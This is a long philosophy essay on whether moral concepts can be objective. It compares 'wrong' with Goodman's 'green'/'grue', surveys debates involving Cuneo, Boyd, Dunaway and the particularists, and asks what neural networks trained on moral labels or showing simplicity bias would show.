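The conclusion is modest, since a concept can survive one objection and still fail to be objective. The claim that judgments about "green" are objective is also ambiguous. "This emerald is green" is true or false because of the stone, whatever anyone thinks. But on Goodman's theory, people's own practice sets the standard for judging whether "People ought to expect the next emerald to be green" is true.

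### Elgin, Putnam and a debate about emeralds

The argument's closest precedent is the work of Catherine Elgin, who collaborated with Goodman. In *The Relativity of Fact and the Objectivity of Value*, Elgin (1996) argues that factual judgments are correct only relative to a scheme of categories, which people build for their own purposes, but can still be objective. She thinks the same is true of value judgments. In *Between the Absolute and the Arbitrary*, she rejects the assumption that philosophical answers must be either absolute or arbitrary. For example, English speakers could have drawn the boundary between green and blue elsewhere, but calling a ruby green is still a mistake. This kind of objectivity is weaker than stance-independence if the scheme depends on people's purposes.

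Hilary Putnam attacked the division between facts and values more directly. In *Beyond the Fact/Value Dichotomy*, he opposed the view, which he found in the philosopher Frank Ramsey, that the universe is an uncaring machine and values are just feelings. He argued mainly that science depends on values. When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists prefer the simpler or more coherent one, and to call a theory reasonable is to say that people ought to accept it. Nobody can check these preferences without relying on the same values. If they help us to describe the world correctly, Putnam wrote in a passage that First Things quotes in *Fact/Value Dichotomy*, "that is something we see through the lenses of those very values". So if no value judgment were objective, science would not be objective either.

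Bergström (2002), in *Putnam on the Fact-Value Dichotomy*, rejects Putnam's further claim that without criteria of rational acceptability there would be no empirical world at all. Bergström seems right. People need standards to decide which descriptions to accept, but emeralds contained chromium long before anyone had standards. The more modest claim that scientists rely on values is hard to deny. But those values are simplicity and coherence, and someone could consider them objective while thinking that "cruelty is wrong" expresses a feeling.

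Goodman's emeralds came up in a June 2025 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Debate* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025), a post by a pseudonymous blogger, defended moral realism, the view that some moral truths are stance-independent. In the comments, Peter Wildeford held that every "ought" presupposes some goal or standard. The philosopher Richard Y Chappell, also a realist, disagreed and asked whether there is a fact about whether we should expect future emeralds to be green or grue. If there is, he argued, objective norms for action are no more mysterious than objective norms for prediction.

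Wildeford answered that belief has a built-in goal, to represent reality accurately, and that morality has none. Chappell replied that aiming at the truth does not tell anyone which prediction to make. Suppose every emerald discovered after 2030 turns out to be blue. People in 2025 who expected green emeralds were still reasonable, and people who expected grue ones were not, even though the second group was right. Chappell asked what makes this so. Wildeford then conceded that epistemic norms, the norms for belief, are also relative to a goal, though nearly everybody shares it. He added that epistemic norms vindicate themselves in a way that moral norms do not, because nobody can debate rationally without using them.

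That last reply may protect logical consistency, but it does not help with Chappell's example, because someone who projects "grue" can debate consistently and respect all the evidence so far. So Chappell is right that a person who believes in objective norms of prediction cannot reject moral norms merely because they are norms. But he finds it incredible that we project "green", others might project "grue", and there is nothing more to say, whereas Goodman thought there was little more to say. The emerald example therefore supports Chappell's realism only if entrenchment is *not* the whole explanation of why "green" is projectible, but the numbered argument above depends on its being the whole explanation.

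### Analogy and entailment

Hallvard Lillehammer distinguishes two forms of the strategy in the encyclopedia entry *Companions in Guilt Strategy*. An argument by entailment is meant to show that some moral claims follow from claims people already accept. An argument by analogy is meant to show only that the accepted claims share whatever feature made the moral ones look doubtful. Putnam used both. He argued that scientific norms commit people to objective values, and separately that science and ethics are both full of values. Lillehammer points out that someone can accept that science and ethics are alike in this way and still deny that scientific norms commit people to objective values.

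Entailments are hard to establish, and they may cover too little. Even if rational thought commits people to some values, those need not include rights or obligations, which most sceptics doubt. Analogies are easier to find, but everything resembles everything else in some respect, so the likeness has to concern the feature that caused the doubt, and no other difference can matter more.

The Goodman version is an argument by analogy. The fact that emeralds are green, or that people have predicted that they would be, implies nothing about whether cruelty is wrong. The argument therefore depends on whether a history of predictions and a history of training are alike in the relevant way.

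### Cuneo's argument and its critics

The most discussed argument of this kind is in Terence Cuneo's book *The Normative Web* (2007), and the debate about it shows where the Goodman version is vulnerable. Fletcher's *Uneasy Companions* (2009) sets out its steps. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts (facts about what people have reason to believe). But there are epistemic facts, so there are moral facts. If so, moral realism is true.

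Cuneo argues against moral error theory, Mackie's view that moral judgments are systematically mistaken because they presuppose facts that do not exist. Error theorists object especially to *categorical* reasons, which apply to people regardless of their desires or conventions. Epistemic reasons seem categorical too. Wittwer gives an example in *Moral Error Theory, Explanatory Dispensability and the Limits of Guilt*. Statistics about life expectancy give you reason to believe that you will die before your 120th birthday, even if you desperately want to live longer.

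An error theorist could reject epistemic reasons as well. Cuneo replies that if there is a reason to believe this more general view, the view refutes itself, and if there is none, nobody makes a rational mistake by rejecting it. Cuneo adds that without epistemic reasons, no belief could be better justified than any other, and there could be no arguments for anything.

Fletcher replies that error theorists can offer evidence for their view while denying that evidence gives anyone a categorical reason to believe it. Christopher Cowie builds a dilemma on this distinction between evidence and reasons in *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015). Suppose a departure board shows a train at 08:25. Everyone agrees that this makes it more probable that the train leaves then. If an epistemic reason is just this relation of raising probability, moral reasons no longer have a companion, since error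 theorists never objected to facts about probability. If it is something more, error theorists can accept the probability and deny the reason, as they already deny that torture is wrong.

Cowie had argued in an earlier paper that the comparison with epistemic reasons is either misleading or pointless. If epistemic reasons have some special feature that makes them hard to deny, their existence does not support the existence of moral reasons, which lack it. If they have no such feature, a defender of morality gains nothing by mentioning them. Cosker-Rowland (2015), in *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments*, answers that moral and epistemic reasons are instances of the same relation. "Reason" is not ambiguous as "bank" is. The fact that someone is drowning and only you can help is a reason both to believe that she will die without you and to save her, and one use of the word covers both. Anyone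 who accepts epistemic reasons therefore accepts the puzzling relation, and moral reasons only add more instances of it.

Cosker-Rowland compares this to discovering that your young daughter can correctly answer questions about a remote island she has never heard of. If you somehow know there is no explanation, you should still be sceptical about clairvoyants in general. But you should no longer be confident that she will get the next question about the island wrong.

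This is a good reply if the relation is the same, but Cowie's later dilemma gives reason to doubt that it is. If epistemic reasons reduce to probabilities and moral reasons do not, the word "reason" refers to two different things. Cosker-Rowland notes that defenders of the strategy have argued at length that epistemic reasons are no easier to reduce than moral ones. Neither side has a decisive argument on that point.

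The Goodman version is open to the same kind of attack. The word "because" has different meanings in the claims about "green" and about the network, since a community's record sets the standard for its predictions, while a network's training only causes its outputs. A defender can repair the argument by using the same, weaker meaning in both claims, so that history explains why a community or a network has one concept and not a rival that fits the same cases. The repaired argument is sound, but Cowie could call it redundant, since anyone who grants that a concept's origin doesn't settle whether judgments using it are objective doesn't need the emerald example.

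### What would violate a moral hypothesis?

One blue emerald would violate "all emeralds are green". It is much less clear what could violate "all lies are wrong". If nothing could, moral concepts lack much of what makes "green" legitimate.

One reply is that people test moral rules against their considered judgments. Someone who accepts "all lies are wrong" may think of a person who lies to a murderer about where the intended victim is hiding, and judge that the lie was right. They then have to give up either the rule or the judgment, and Goodman thought people justify rules of inference in the same way. Putnam would add that the contrast with science is less sharp than it looks. The logical positivists held that scientific statements are verifiable and value judgments are not. In *Objectivity and the Science/Ethics Distinction*, Putnam criticises them for assuming that each scientific statement,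 taken in isolation, has its own method of verification. A blue stone, for example, refutes "all emeralds are green" only if it is an emerald and the light is normal.

This reply shows that people can correct their moral beliefs, but those beliefs are still tested differently from beliefs about emeralds. A jeweller who has never doubted that emeralds are green can open a box and find a blue one, because the stone affects what the jeweller sees. A considered judgment about lying, by contrast, comes from the same upbringing as the rule it is supposed to test. Baumberger and Brun argue in their work on Elgin that agreement between rules and judgments isn't enough even for understanding a subject, because the theory must also meet some external standard of rightness. The stones can provide this standard for emeralds, but anyone who wants to use the Goodman version as a positive argument has to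 say what provides it for morality. A network's test set can't provide it, because the labels only record people's verdicts.

### Entrenched prejudice

Prejudices can be as well entrenched as any moral concept. Suppose people in some society have for centuries sorted one another into "noble" and "base", and have used these words to predict who will be honest and who can learn to read, and to decide who deserves to own land. A network trained on their verdicts might predict very accurately how they would classify new people. If a long history were enough to make a concept objective, "base" would be objective too.

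The numbered argument does not imply this, because its conclusion is only that a history does not count *against* objectivity. But the example refutes the stronger claim that a concept fit for projection already has all the objectivity morality needs. "Base" may be perfectly good for predicting what members of that society will say about one another.

A defender of the stronger claim could answer that such prejudices don't survive scrutiny. Some of the society's predictions are false, and a few "base" children who learn to read would show this. But no such observation refutes the judgment that base people *deserve* less. People will revise that judgment only if it conflicts with their other judgments, such as that nobody should suffer for an accident of birth, and they care about the conflict. In *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, Elijah Millgram doubts that the pressure to reconcile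 rules with judgments reliably drives change across the board. A society may also reconcile them in the wrong direction, by deciding that birth is no accident.

Chappell faced a similar question in the forum debate, when Neel Nanda asked what he would say to someone who thinks that most people do not deserve happiness. Chappell said he would check whether the view is ad hoc or fails to treat like cases alike. If it passed those checks, he thought the two sides might be unable to persuade each other, but at least one would still be mistaken. A realist can say this, but someone who relies on entrenchment alone can only say that the two sides belong to different traditions, unless the tradition of the person who holds the view contains grounds for rejecting it.

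### Lowering science instead of raising morality

Lillehammer warns that a likeness can cut both ways. A person who learns that colour predictions and moral judgments rest on the same kind of history might conclude that the predictions are less objective than they seemed. The following three claims cannot all be true:

- Entrenchment is what makes "green" fit for prediction.
- Nothing that depends on human practice in this way is objective.
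- It is objectively reasonable to expect green emeralds.

Elgin would reject the claim about human practice. Lewis's followers would reject the claim about entrenchment, because they think natural properties explain why "green" is projectible. Wildeford would reject the claim that the expectation is objectively reasonable, at least in Chappell's sense. The emerald example does not show which of them is right, and only Elgin's choice supports moral objectivity.

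Giving up that claim is also less drastic than Cuneo's discussion of epistemic reasons suggests. People could accept that their standard for predictions depends on their practice, yet still expect emeralds to be green and agree that the emeralds' actual color determines whose predictions are correct. Morality may have nothing comparable that determines whose judgments are correct.

Fletcher mentions another difference that a critic could use. Moral norms vary a great deal between cultures, whereas it is hard even to imagine a coherent set of epistemic norms that differs from ours as much. Goodman did imagine one, on which people should project "grue", but nobody has ever lived by such norms, while many societies have lived by moral norms that others find abhorrent. Because people share less in ethics than in prediction, an appeal to shared practice supports less there, though the variation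 doesn't prove that there is no right answer.

### A network trained on human text

When a language model sorts new acts into moral categories much as people do, this is very weak evidence that human moral concepts follow something real. The model learned from a record of human judgments and inherited the entrenchment of the concepts used in them, so its agreement with people is not independent evidence.

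Evidence favours a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose a model trained on human text has a 95% chance of reproducing human moral verdicts if wrongness is stance-independent, and the same chance if wrongness is only a matter of human attitudes. Observing the agreement then multiplies the odds between the two views by 0.95/0.95, which is 1, so it leaves them unchanged. The chances would differ only if the model had a source of information about wrongness other than what people say about it.

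### What survives

The argument rebuts the objection that a network's moral concept can't be objective *because* the network learned it from a particular set of examples. That inference is invalid, since it would also rule out an objective concept of green. But critics of moral objectivity have a better argument, which concerns what the concept's history leaves out.

Wittwer discusses a version due to Richard Joyce and Jonas Olson. They argue that natural selection explains why people have the moral beliefs they do, and that the explanation works equally well whether "wrong" picks out a real property or, like "witch" and "ghost", picks out nothing. If moral facts explain nothing about our beliefs, they say, we should not believe in them. Perceptual beliefs are different because they helped our ancestors by being true, so any explanation of them has to mention what people perceived. Wittwer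 argues that epistemic facts can't serve as companions here either. The rule that we should not believe in superfluous facts is itself a norm for belief, so anyone who used it to reject epistemic facts would be relying on what they reject.

Colour is no better as a companion in guilt. An explanation of why a network learned "green" from photographs of gemstones will mention green stones, because they affected the light that reached the camera. An explanation of why a network learned "wrong" from labelled descriptions needs to mention only the descriptions, the labels and the network's design. That explanation includes wrongness only if wrongness helps to explain why people chose those labels.

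A positive case for objectivity would need more than the rebuttal. On Lillehammer's account, as Fletcher describes it, a subject is objective only if people can be wrong about it and at least one further condition holds. Either realism is true of the subject, or its concepts are *rationally inescapable*. In one sense, a concept is rationally inescapable if competent people cannot reasonably disagree about what it applies to, which is true of "square" but not of "funny". Considered judgments make it possible to be wrong in applying moral concepts, but subjectivists accept that too. The Goodman version does not establish either further condition. To establish realism, its defenders would have to show that the cruelty of an act helps explain why people call it wrong, and that being wrong is more than being the kind of act that people condemn.

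## Whether moral properties are natural properties

If wrong acts really resemble one another, as green things do, then "wrong" could be fit for projection because of the acts themselves and not just because people habitually condemn them. Moral realists could then claim for "wrong" what Lewis claimed for "green". But "natural" has two senses here. In ethics, a natural property is usually one of the sort the sciences study, and G. E. Moore denied that goodness is one. In Lewis's sense, which is the one that matters for projection, a property is natural if things that share it are really alike. Moore's followers could consistently say that goodness is natural in Lewis's sense, since good things might be alike in a way that no science describes.

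### Boyd's cluster of human goods

In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Boyd proposes that moral goodness is a property cluster, like a biological species. He starts with things that satisfy important human needs. These goods probably include love and friendship, cooperation, art, physical recreation and control over one's own life. In moderation, they tend to support one another. Social conditions such as mutual respect, education and political democracy also help keep them together. Boyd defines moral goodness by the goods and the mechanisms that unify them, so an act or policy is good to the extent that it promotes either.

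Boyd uses health as a model for ethics. Nobody can strictly define "healthy", but medical theory settles many hard cases, sometimes against people's first impressions, and leaves others without an answer. He expects ethics to be similar. He also compares moral choice to designing a car, where economy, performance and comfort fit together fairly well within limits but conflict if engineers push any of them to an extreme.

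Boyd's theory offers an answer to the complaint that nothing could violate a moral hypothesis, because he thinks political and social experiments do for ethics some of what observation does for science. He argues that people could learn how democracy supports other human goods, and see how peculiar slavery was, only after some limited democracies existed. If he is right, "good" is projectible in much the way "tiger" is. Finding that a society meets some human needs gives us reason to expect that it meets others, and this expectation can turn out to be false.

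Whether human goods cluster in this way is an empirical question, but clustering alone would not make the cluster moral goodness. Fear, secrecy and obedience may sustain one another in a tyranny without being good. Boyd's cluster is a plausible candidate only because he assumes that morality is about meeting human needs, which is itself a moral view. He openly describes this view as a form of consequentialism and, without defending it against its rivals, offers it as a worked example of how a realist could proceed.

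### Moral words as pointing to a privileged property

Boyd holds that "good" refers to this cluster because the cluster regulates, however imperfectly, how people use the word. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. People on another planet use "good" to praise and guide conduct just as we do, but a different property regulates their use. If they called an act good and we denied it, it seems obvious that we would be contradicting each other. Boyd's theory implies that we would not, because their word refers to that other property.

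Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson answer with reference magnetism, the idea that the correct interpretation of a word favours more natural properties. In *Realism and Fundamentality in Ethics and Elsewhere* (2013), Dunaway argues that moral realism is best understood as the claim that moral properties are highly *fundamental*, a notion close to Lewis's naturalness. If one moral property is much more fundamental than the alternatives, both planets' words can refer to it even though the two peoples apply them differently. The two peoples are then disagreeing about a single property, and at least one side is mistaken.

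Dunaway and McPherson add that realists should explain why moral words keep the same reference across such differences when many other words do not. If the lakes on another planet held a liquid chemically different from our water, we would probably say that its people meant something different by "water". Magnetism can explain the contrast if the two liquids are about equally natural, so that how people use the word determines which liquid it refers to, while one moral property is more natural than its competitors.

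Dunaway has another reason to define realism this way. George Berkeley believed in tables but thought they were collections of ideas, and few people would call him a realist about tables. So realism about a subject takes more than believing that its objects exist. It also seems to come in degrees, as fundamentality does. Dunaway does not defend the notion of fundamentality and presents his conclusions as conditional on it. His argument therefore shows what a privileged moral property would explain. This gives us some reason to believe in such a property only if no other theory explains the same things equally well.

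### Long definitions and equally natural rivals

By Lewis's rough measure, a property is less natural the longer its definition in perfectly natural terms. Wrongness is very unnatural by this measure, because a physical definition of it would have to cover theft, for example, and therefore ownership, and therefore the laws and customs that make something a person's property. Boyd accepts that there is no such definition. He thinks that goodness is probably a physical property, but denies that this means anyone could define it physically. Adams (2003) explains in *Anticonsequentialism and Transcendence* that Boyd thinks the causal roles that fix what moral terms refer to are too complex for reductive definitions.

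This is no great problem for Boyd, who explains kinds by the mechanisms behind them and would say the same of tigers. But it is a problem for anyone who combines his cluster with Lewis's version of magnetism, because a property with a very long definition would attract reference only weakly. Dunaway avoids this by treating "more fundamental than" as a basic notion, not easily definable in terms of what is perfectly fundamental. Wrongness could then be highly fundamental however long its physical definition is. But a realist who gives up Lewis's measure needs another reason to think that wrongness is more fundamental than, say, being illegal in France. The obvious reason would be that wrongness explains more, but critics such as Joyce and Olson dispute whether it explains anything.

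David Mokriski argues that magnetism would also affect which moral theory people should accept. If "wrong" refers to the most natural property that fits its use reasonably well, then a certain kind of simplicity counts in favour of a moral theory's truth. This gives single-principle theories such as utilitarianism an advantage over W. D. Ross's theory, which lists several basic duties, such as gratitude, with no formula for weighing them. Realists who rely on magnetism therefore can't claim to be neutral between moral theories. But it would be odd to abandon a duty of gratitude partly because of a theory about how words refer.

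The more serious worry is that several moral properties may be equally natural. Suppose that one society uses "wrong" for acts that cause avoidable suffering, and another uses it for acts that violate rules everybody could reasonably accept. Both use the word to blame people and to decide what to do. Neither property is grue-like, and neither has an obviously shorter definition. If they are equally natural, magnetism favours neither, so the two societies may mean different things by "wrong" and not be disagreeing after all.

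Matti Eklund has explored the possibility of such *alternative normative concepts*, which guide action just as ours do but apply to different acts. He asks whether anything could make one set of concepts the right one to use. We could say that people *ought* to use ours, but members of the other society could say, with their own word for "ought", that people should use theirs. Sider's answer to Dasgupta does not help much here, because he dismissed "shmought" for being far less natural than "ought", and Eklund's alternatives need not be gerrymandered. A realist could deny that the rivals are possible by arguing that any word with the same role in guiding action must refer to the same property. The role, rather than naturalness, would then explain the shared reference.

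### Whether wrong acts share a visible pattern

All these views assume that wrong acts have something in common. John McDowell questioned whether people without moral interests could see what it is. In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), he criticized the view that moral judgments express attitudes. As Croom explains, philosophers who hold this view typically divide the meaning of a word like "cruel" into a neutral description and a negative attitude. If they are right, someone could learn which acts are cruel without sharing or even understanding the attitude.

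McDowell replied that there may be no neutral description to learn. Philosophers call the idea that moral concepts have no pattern in non-moral terms *shapelessness*. Most philosophers accept *supervenience*, the principle that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. But acts that share a moral property could satisfy this principle and still form an endless list with nothing else in common. *Shapelessness in Context*, by Väyrynen, quotes an example from Margaret Little. People can be cruel by kicking a dog, teasing someone who is easily hurt or forgetting to invite a friend to a party, but a doctor who causes pain with a spinal tap is not being cruel. In Simon Kirchin's example, refusing chocolate to a child who badly wants it might be cruel, but it could be kind if the child's teeth are at risk, and sharing might be kinder after all if somebody has just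 hurt the child's feelings.

Debbie Roberts gives an argument for shapelessness, the claim that the acts covered by an evaluative term such as "cruel" share no neutral pattern. If cruel acts did share one, an outsider could learn to imitate the community's use of "cruel" without engaging with its evaluations. Roberts finds this implausible, and thinks shapelessness readily explains why the outsider would fail.

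Väyrynen distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the thesis. The weak version is only that the *meaning* of a moral word includes no neutral pattern. This is easy to accept and has few consequences, since no one could learn from the meaning of "water" that water is H₂O either. The strong version is that the acts to which the word correctly applies have no real similarity in neutral terms. That would rule out any neutral account of what wrong acts have in common. But Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the strong version in the literature, and McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against it.

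Väyrynen also argues that shapelessness is not peculiar to ethics. Someone who didn't know what pain is might be unable to extend a list of painful things if the list described them without mentioning pain. Biologists similarly recognise bodily structures that keep their role in development even when the underlying genes change. Yet few people conclude that pain or anatomy is unreal. Väyrynen's point seems right, so shapelessness is not an argument against realism. Wrong acts could really be alike in being wrong even if no other vocabulary captures the likeness. But shapelessness does make the likeness hard to confirm, because someone who doubts it can't check it in terms they already accept.

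### The reply from learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that there must be a neutral pattern, because otherwise nobody could learn moral words. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), they begin with how new information changes our verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. We then learn that breaking it saved a life and judge it right, until we learn that many more people died as a result.

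Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out an argument by Jackson and his colleagues. People learn the word "wrong" from finitely many acts, but can then apply it to acts they have never come across. Jackson and his colleagues argue that the best explanation is that people have picked up something the examples have in common. This need not be a single feature. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that games have only overlapping resemblances, but they reply that every game might still have at least one feature from some list, and that this is a pattern too. They add that words apply to things because of how those things are. If wrong acts shared no pattern apart from being wrong, it would be incredible that people apply the word to them so consistently.

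Their opponents are *particularists*, who deny that morality consists of general principles. Jonathan Dancy, the best known of them, holds that a feature can count for an act in one situation and against it in another. For example, the fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it at a party and a reason not to make it at a funeral. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy denies that learning moral concepts from examples requires similarities that particularists must reject. He appeals to the work of the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one. This suggests that they learn what typical birds are like rather than a feature that all birds share. In the philosopher John Horty's account of reasoning with defaults, such as "birds fly", people can similarly use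 a generalisation while recognising exceptions.

These replies are good objections to a *shared feature*, but not to a pattern in the broader sense. "Closer to the typical birds than to the typical non-birds" is a definite rule once someone has fixed the typical cases and a way to measure closeness. A set of defaults with known exceptions is also a rule, even if it is long. Jay Garfield objects that a pattern must be short and clear for finite creatures to learn it, yet nobody has stated one even for "game". But people often follow rules they cannot state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes that a person can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical even if rules determine whether it is grammatical.

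McDowell's own view suggests instead that the pattern lies in people's shared responses and not in the acts. Tsu imagines an old man in colourful clothes who dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer may recognise this as filial piety, while a foreigner could watch several such dances, notice what they have in common, and still not see why the word applies. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could reply that the observer's upbringing has trained a finite brain to sort acts by some rule. It probably has, but the simplest description of that rule might be "what people with this upbringing would call pious", which would be no evidence that the acts are alike apart from people's responses to them.

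Tsu also points out that people can consistently apply "grue". A more ordinary example is "jade", which people reliably apply to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemical composition. Whether the minerals count as similar depends on how one measures similarity, and Tsu complains that Jackson and his colleagues never say which measure they use.

"Jade" shows why the argument from learning doesn't establish naturalness. People can learn from examples which stones to call jade, but if they analyse a jadeite bracelet, they can't assume that a nephrite bracelet has the same composition. Learning when to apply a word is different from discovering something about some of the things it covers that also holds for the rest. The argument from learning makes it likely that some rule connects the non-moral facts with people's use of "wrong", but Quine, Lewis and Boyd were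 looking for a similarity that also explains why such discoveries are possible.

### What a network that learns "wrong" would show

When Jackson and his colleagues challenged particularists to explain moral learning, Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. Marcello Guarini examined this suggestion in *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013) with a small network that reads a description of an act one phrase at a time. In each case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, with six possible motives and eight possible consequences. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases to classify acts as permissible or impermissible, then tested it on 267.

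The network has 24 units between its input and its output, so each case corresponds to a point in a 24-dimensional space. Guarini never told the network which cases were similar, but it arranged them in this space as a by-product of learning to classify them. The points varied most along a direction that neatly separated permissible acts from impermissible ones. The network placed killing to escape a burden that someone else has imposed among the impermissible acts, but Guarini argues that it can also be seen as closer to the permissible ones, which include allowing someone to die for the same reason. How close two cases are again depends on the measure of distance, and Guarini prefers one that accounts for how each group of points is spread out.

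Guarini concludes that the network is easier to understand with principles than without them. These principles are *contributory*, which means that killing, for example, always counts against an act, but its weight can vary with the circumstances and other considerations can outweigh it. His earlier paper *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* also used networks to question Dancy's suggestion. So an experiment that Dancy hoped would help particularism gives some support to a position between particularism and the view of its opponents. The support is limited, because the network had only a few kinds of act to sort and Guarini had already divided them into morally relevant phrases. The task is harder for a network that must first learn which features are morally relevant, such as motives rather than shirt colours.

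Suppose that engineers trained a much larger network on thousands of labelled descriptions, and that its labels matched people's for almost all new acts. This would show that a pattern in the descriptions is enough to reproduce the labels, at least for acts like those in the test. It would also be evidence against Roberts's claim that an outsider could not learn to imitate a community's moral vocabulary, but only if the descriptions avoided words like "betrayed" and "murdered", which already contain much of the verdict, and only if the network were a real outsider. A language model trained on millions of moral arguments has had plenty of contact with human evaluations, whether or not it shares them.

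Success would not show that the pattern is natural. A gemstone network with a few internal units could learn "grue" from suitable labels if its examples included stones from before and after *t*, but "grue" would be no more natural. A large network might also have learned a long patchwork of rules that happens to match human verdicts. Failure would not prove McDowell right either, since the network might have had too few examples or an unsuitable design.

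Success would not show that the pattern is *wrongness*, either. Shapelessness, as Väyrynen notes, is a thesis about the acts to which a word correctly applies, and competent speakers can be mistaken about which acts those are. If the labellers all thought it wrong to lend money at interest, a network that accurately predicted their labels would classify such lending as wrong. Engineers could find that its outputs differed from another community's labels, but they could not tell from either set of labels which community was right.

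Boyd's theory suggests a test that goes beyond the labels. If goodness is a cluster of goods that support one another, the acts that a network classifies as wrong should tend to damage trust, health and cooperation in ways that their descriptions didn't mention. Finding such effects in new cases would be evidence that the network had learned a causally unified property, although someone who rejects Boyd's view of morality could still deny that the property is wrongness.

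## Whether a network's preference for simple functions is arbitrary

When a network learns "green" from labelled stones or "wrong" from labelled acts, countless rules fit the labels, and the network usually learns one of the simpler ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. Lewis's followers would say that such a rule is simple because the things it groups are really alike, which is a reason to trust the network on new cases. Goodman's followers would say that the rule is simple only in the terms engineers chose for the inputs, so the bias merely continues a human habit, much as Goodman thought the choice of "green" over "grue" does.

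### Counting functions on seven bits

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the bias toward simple functions in a setting small enough to count every possible function. Each function takes seven bits and returns one, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions. They trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the rest. Whatever the labels, 2⁶⁴ (about 2 × 10¹⁹) functions fit the training set perfectly, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the test.

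They began with networks that had not yet seen any data. They drew the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. The share of draws that produce a function *f* is its prior probability, *P*(*f*). To estimate how complex *f* is, they listed its 128 outputs, with the inputs in a fixed order, and applied a standard compression method that exploits repeated patterns. They found that

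*P*(*f*) ≲ 2⁻ᵃᴷ⁺ᵇ

where *K* is the complexity of *f*, and *a* and *b* are constants. This is only an upper bound, so some simple functions may be rare, but no complex function can be common.

A bias toward simple functions can still be too weak to make a random network likely to compute one. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and a random network's function is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the probabilities fall more slowly than that, the function is more likely to be complex, because there are so many more complex functions.

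Earlier researchers had observed simplicity bias but could not change it much, so some other property of networks might have explained their success. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias in networks whose units use tanh, an S-shaped function, by raising the standard deviation of the starting weights from 1 to 8. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but randomly drawn weights now mostly produced complex ones. After training, both kinds of network fitted all 64 examples. Those with a standard deviation of 1 most often learned a function simpler than the true one, and those with a standard deviation of 8 most often learned a more complex one. The latter made far more test errors when the true function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. Raising the standard deviation also led to more errors on handwritten digits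 and small photographs.

This is good evidence that simplicity bias helps to cause successful generalisation. It also shows that "prefer simple rules" is too vague to explain that success. A weakened bias might still count as a form of Occam's razor yet perform much worse, as an earlier version of the paper pointed out (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*).

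The experiment does not explain why a network would favour "green". Suppose that the first of the seven bits records time, the second records colour, and the other five are irrelevant. With the inputs in numerical order, the outputs for "green" are 32 zeros, 32 ones, 32 zeros and 32 ones. The outputs for "grue" are 32 zeros, 64 ones and 32 zeros. Both lists are very compressible, so this measure gives no clear reason to expect one rule over the other. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures of complexity, so the general trend doesn't depend on this one. But re-encoding the inputs changes their order, and for any function that returns 1 on exactly half the inputs, some encoding gives the very simple list of 64 zeros followed by 64 ones.

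### The match with real data

A bias towards simplicity helps only if the true rules are simple. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that in practice they usually are. The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all labellings, almost none of which can be compressed, but real labels can be. Suppose two people have the same photographs and one wants to send the other the labels. With ten equally common classes, sending them directly takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits per label. The sender could instead transmit a trained network and then correct its predictions, which takes about −log₂ *p* bits for a label to which the network gave probability *p*. If the second method takes fewer bits in total, including those needed to send the network, the labels have structure. Goldblum and colleagues found this for two standard sets of photographs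 and for most of the tables of data they tried.

They also found that networks keep their preference for simple functions on kinds of data they were not designed for. They turned the rows of tables about subjects such as airline delays into small images, with one pixel for each column, and gave these to a network designed for photographs. Neighbouring pixels were no longer related, but the network still predicted well on new rows. Even language models with random weights produced repetitive ten-bit sequences much more often than irregular ones.

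Mingard and colleagues conclude that the biases of successful networks must "recapitulate something deep about the structure of the natural world", which is close to what Lewis's followers would say. Their conclusion reasonably explains why one kind of network can succeed at so many tasks, but the match is between networks and data *as people record them*. A table of flight delays has columns such as airline and hour because people already use those categories. Goldblum and colleagues define complexity relative to a fixed language, and data that compress well in ordinary terms also compress well in grue-like terms, apart from the fixed length added by translation. So the match helps explain why networks do better than chance, but not why they would project "green" rather than "grue".

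### Designs that prefer complex functions

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) show in *Neural Redshift* that a network's simplicity bias depends on particular components. If every possible network had this bias, its match with real data would be a remarkable coincidence. They gave random weights to networks of many designs and measured how rapidly the outputs varied across a grid of inputs, along with two other kinds of complexity.

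Networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, produced simple functions at any depth and with weights of any size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose sharply as the networks became deeper or their weights larger. Two other common components reduced complexity: residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalization, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard average and spread. Multiplying internal signals together increased it. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for any frequency. Its functions looked like white noise, and the network was useless in practice, although training worked as usual.

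They then gave networks a task for which a preference for simple functions is a handicap. Each input was a list of whole numbers, and the label depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by 10, 7 or 4. With smaller divisors, the label changes more often as the sum increases. ReLU networks could fit the training examples in every version, but they predicted new cases well only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other units learned all three versions once the researchers tuned the scale of the signals.

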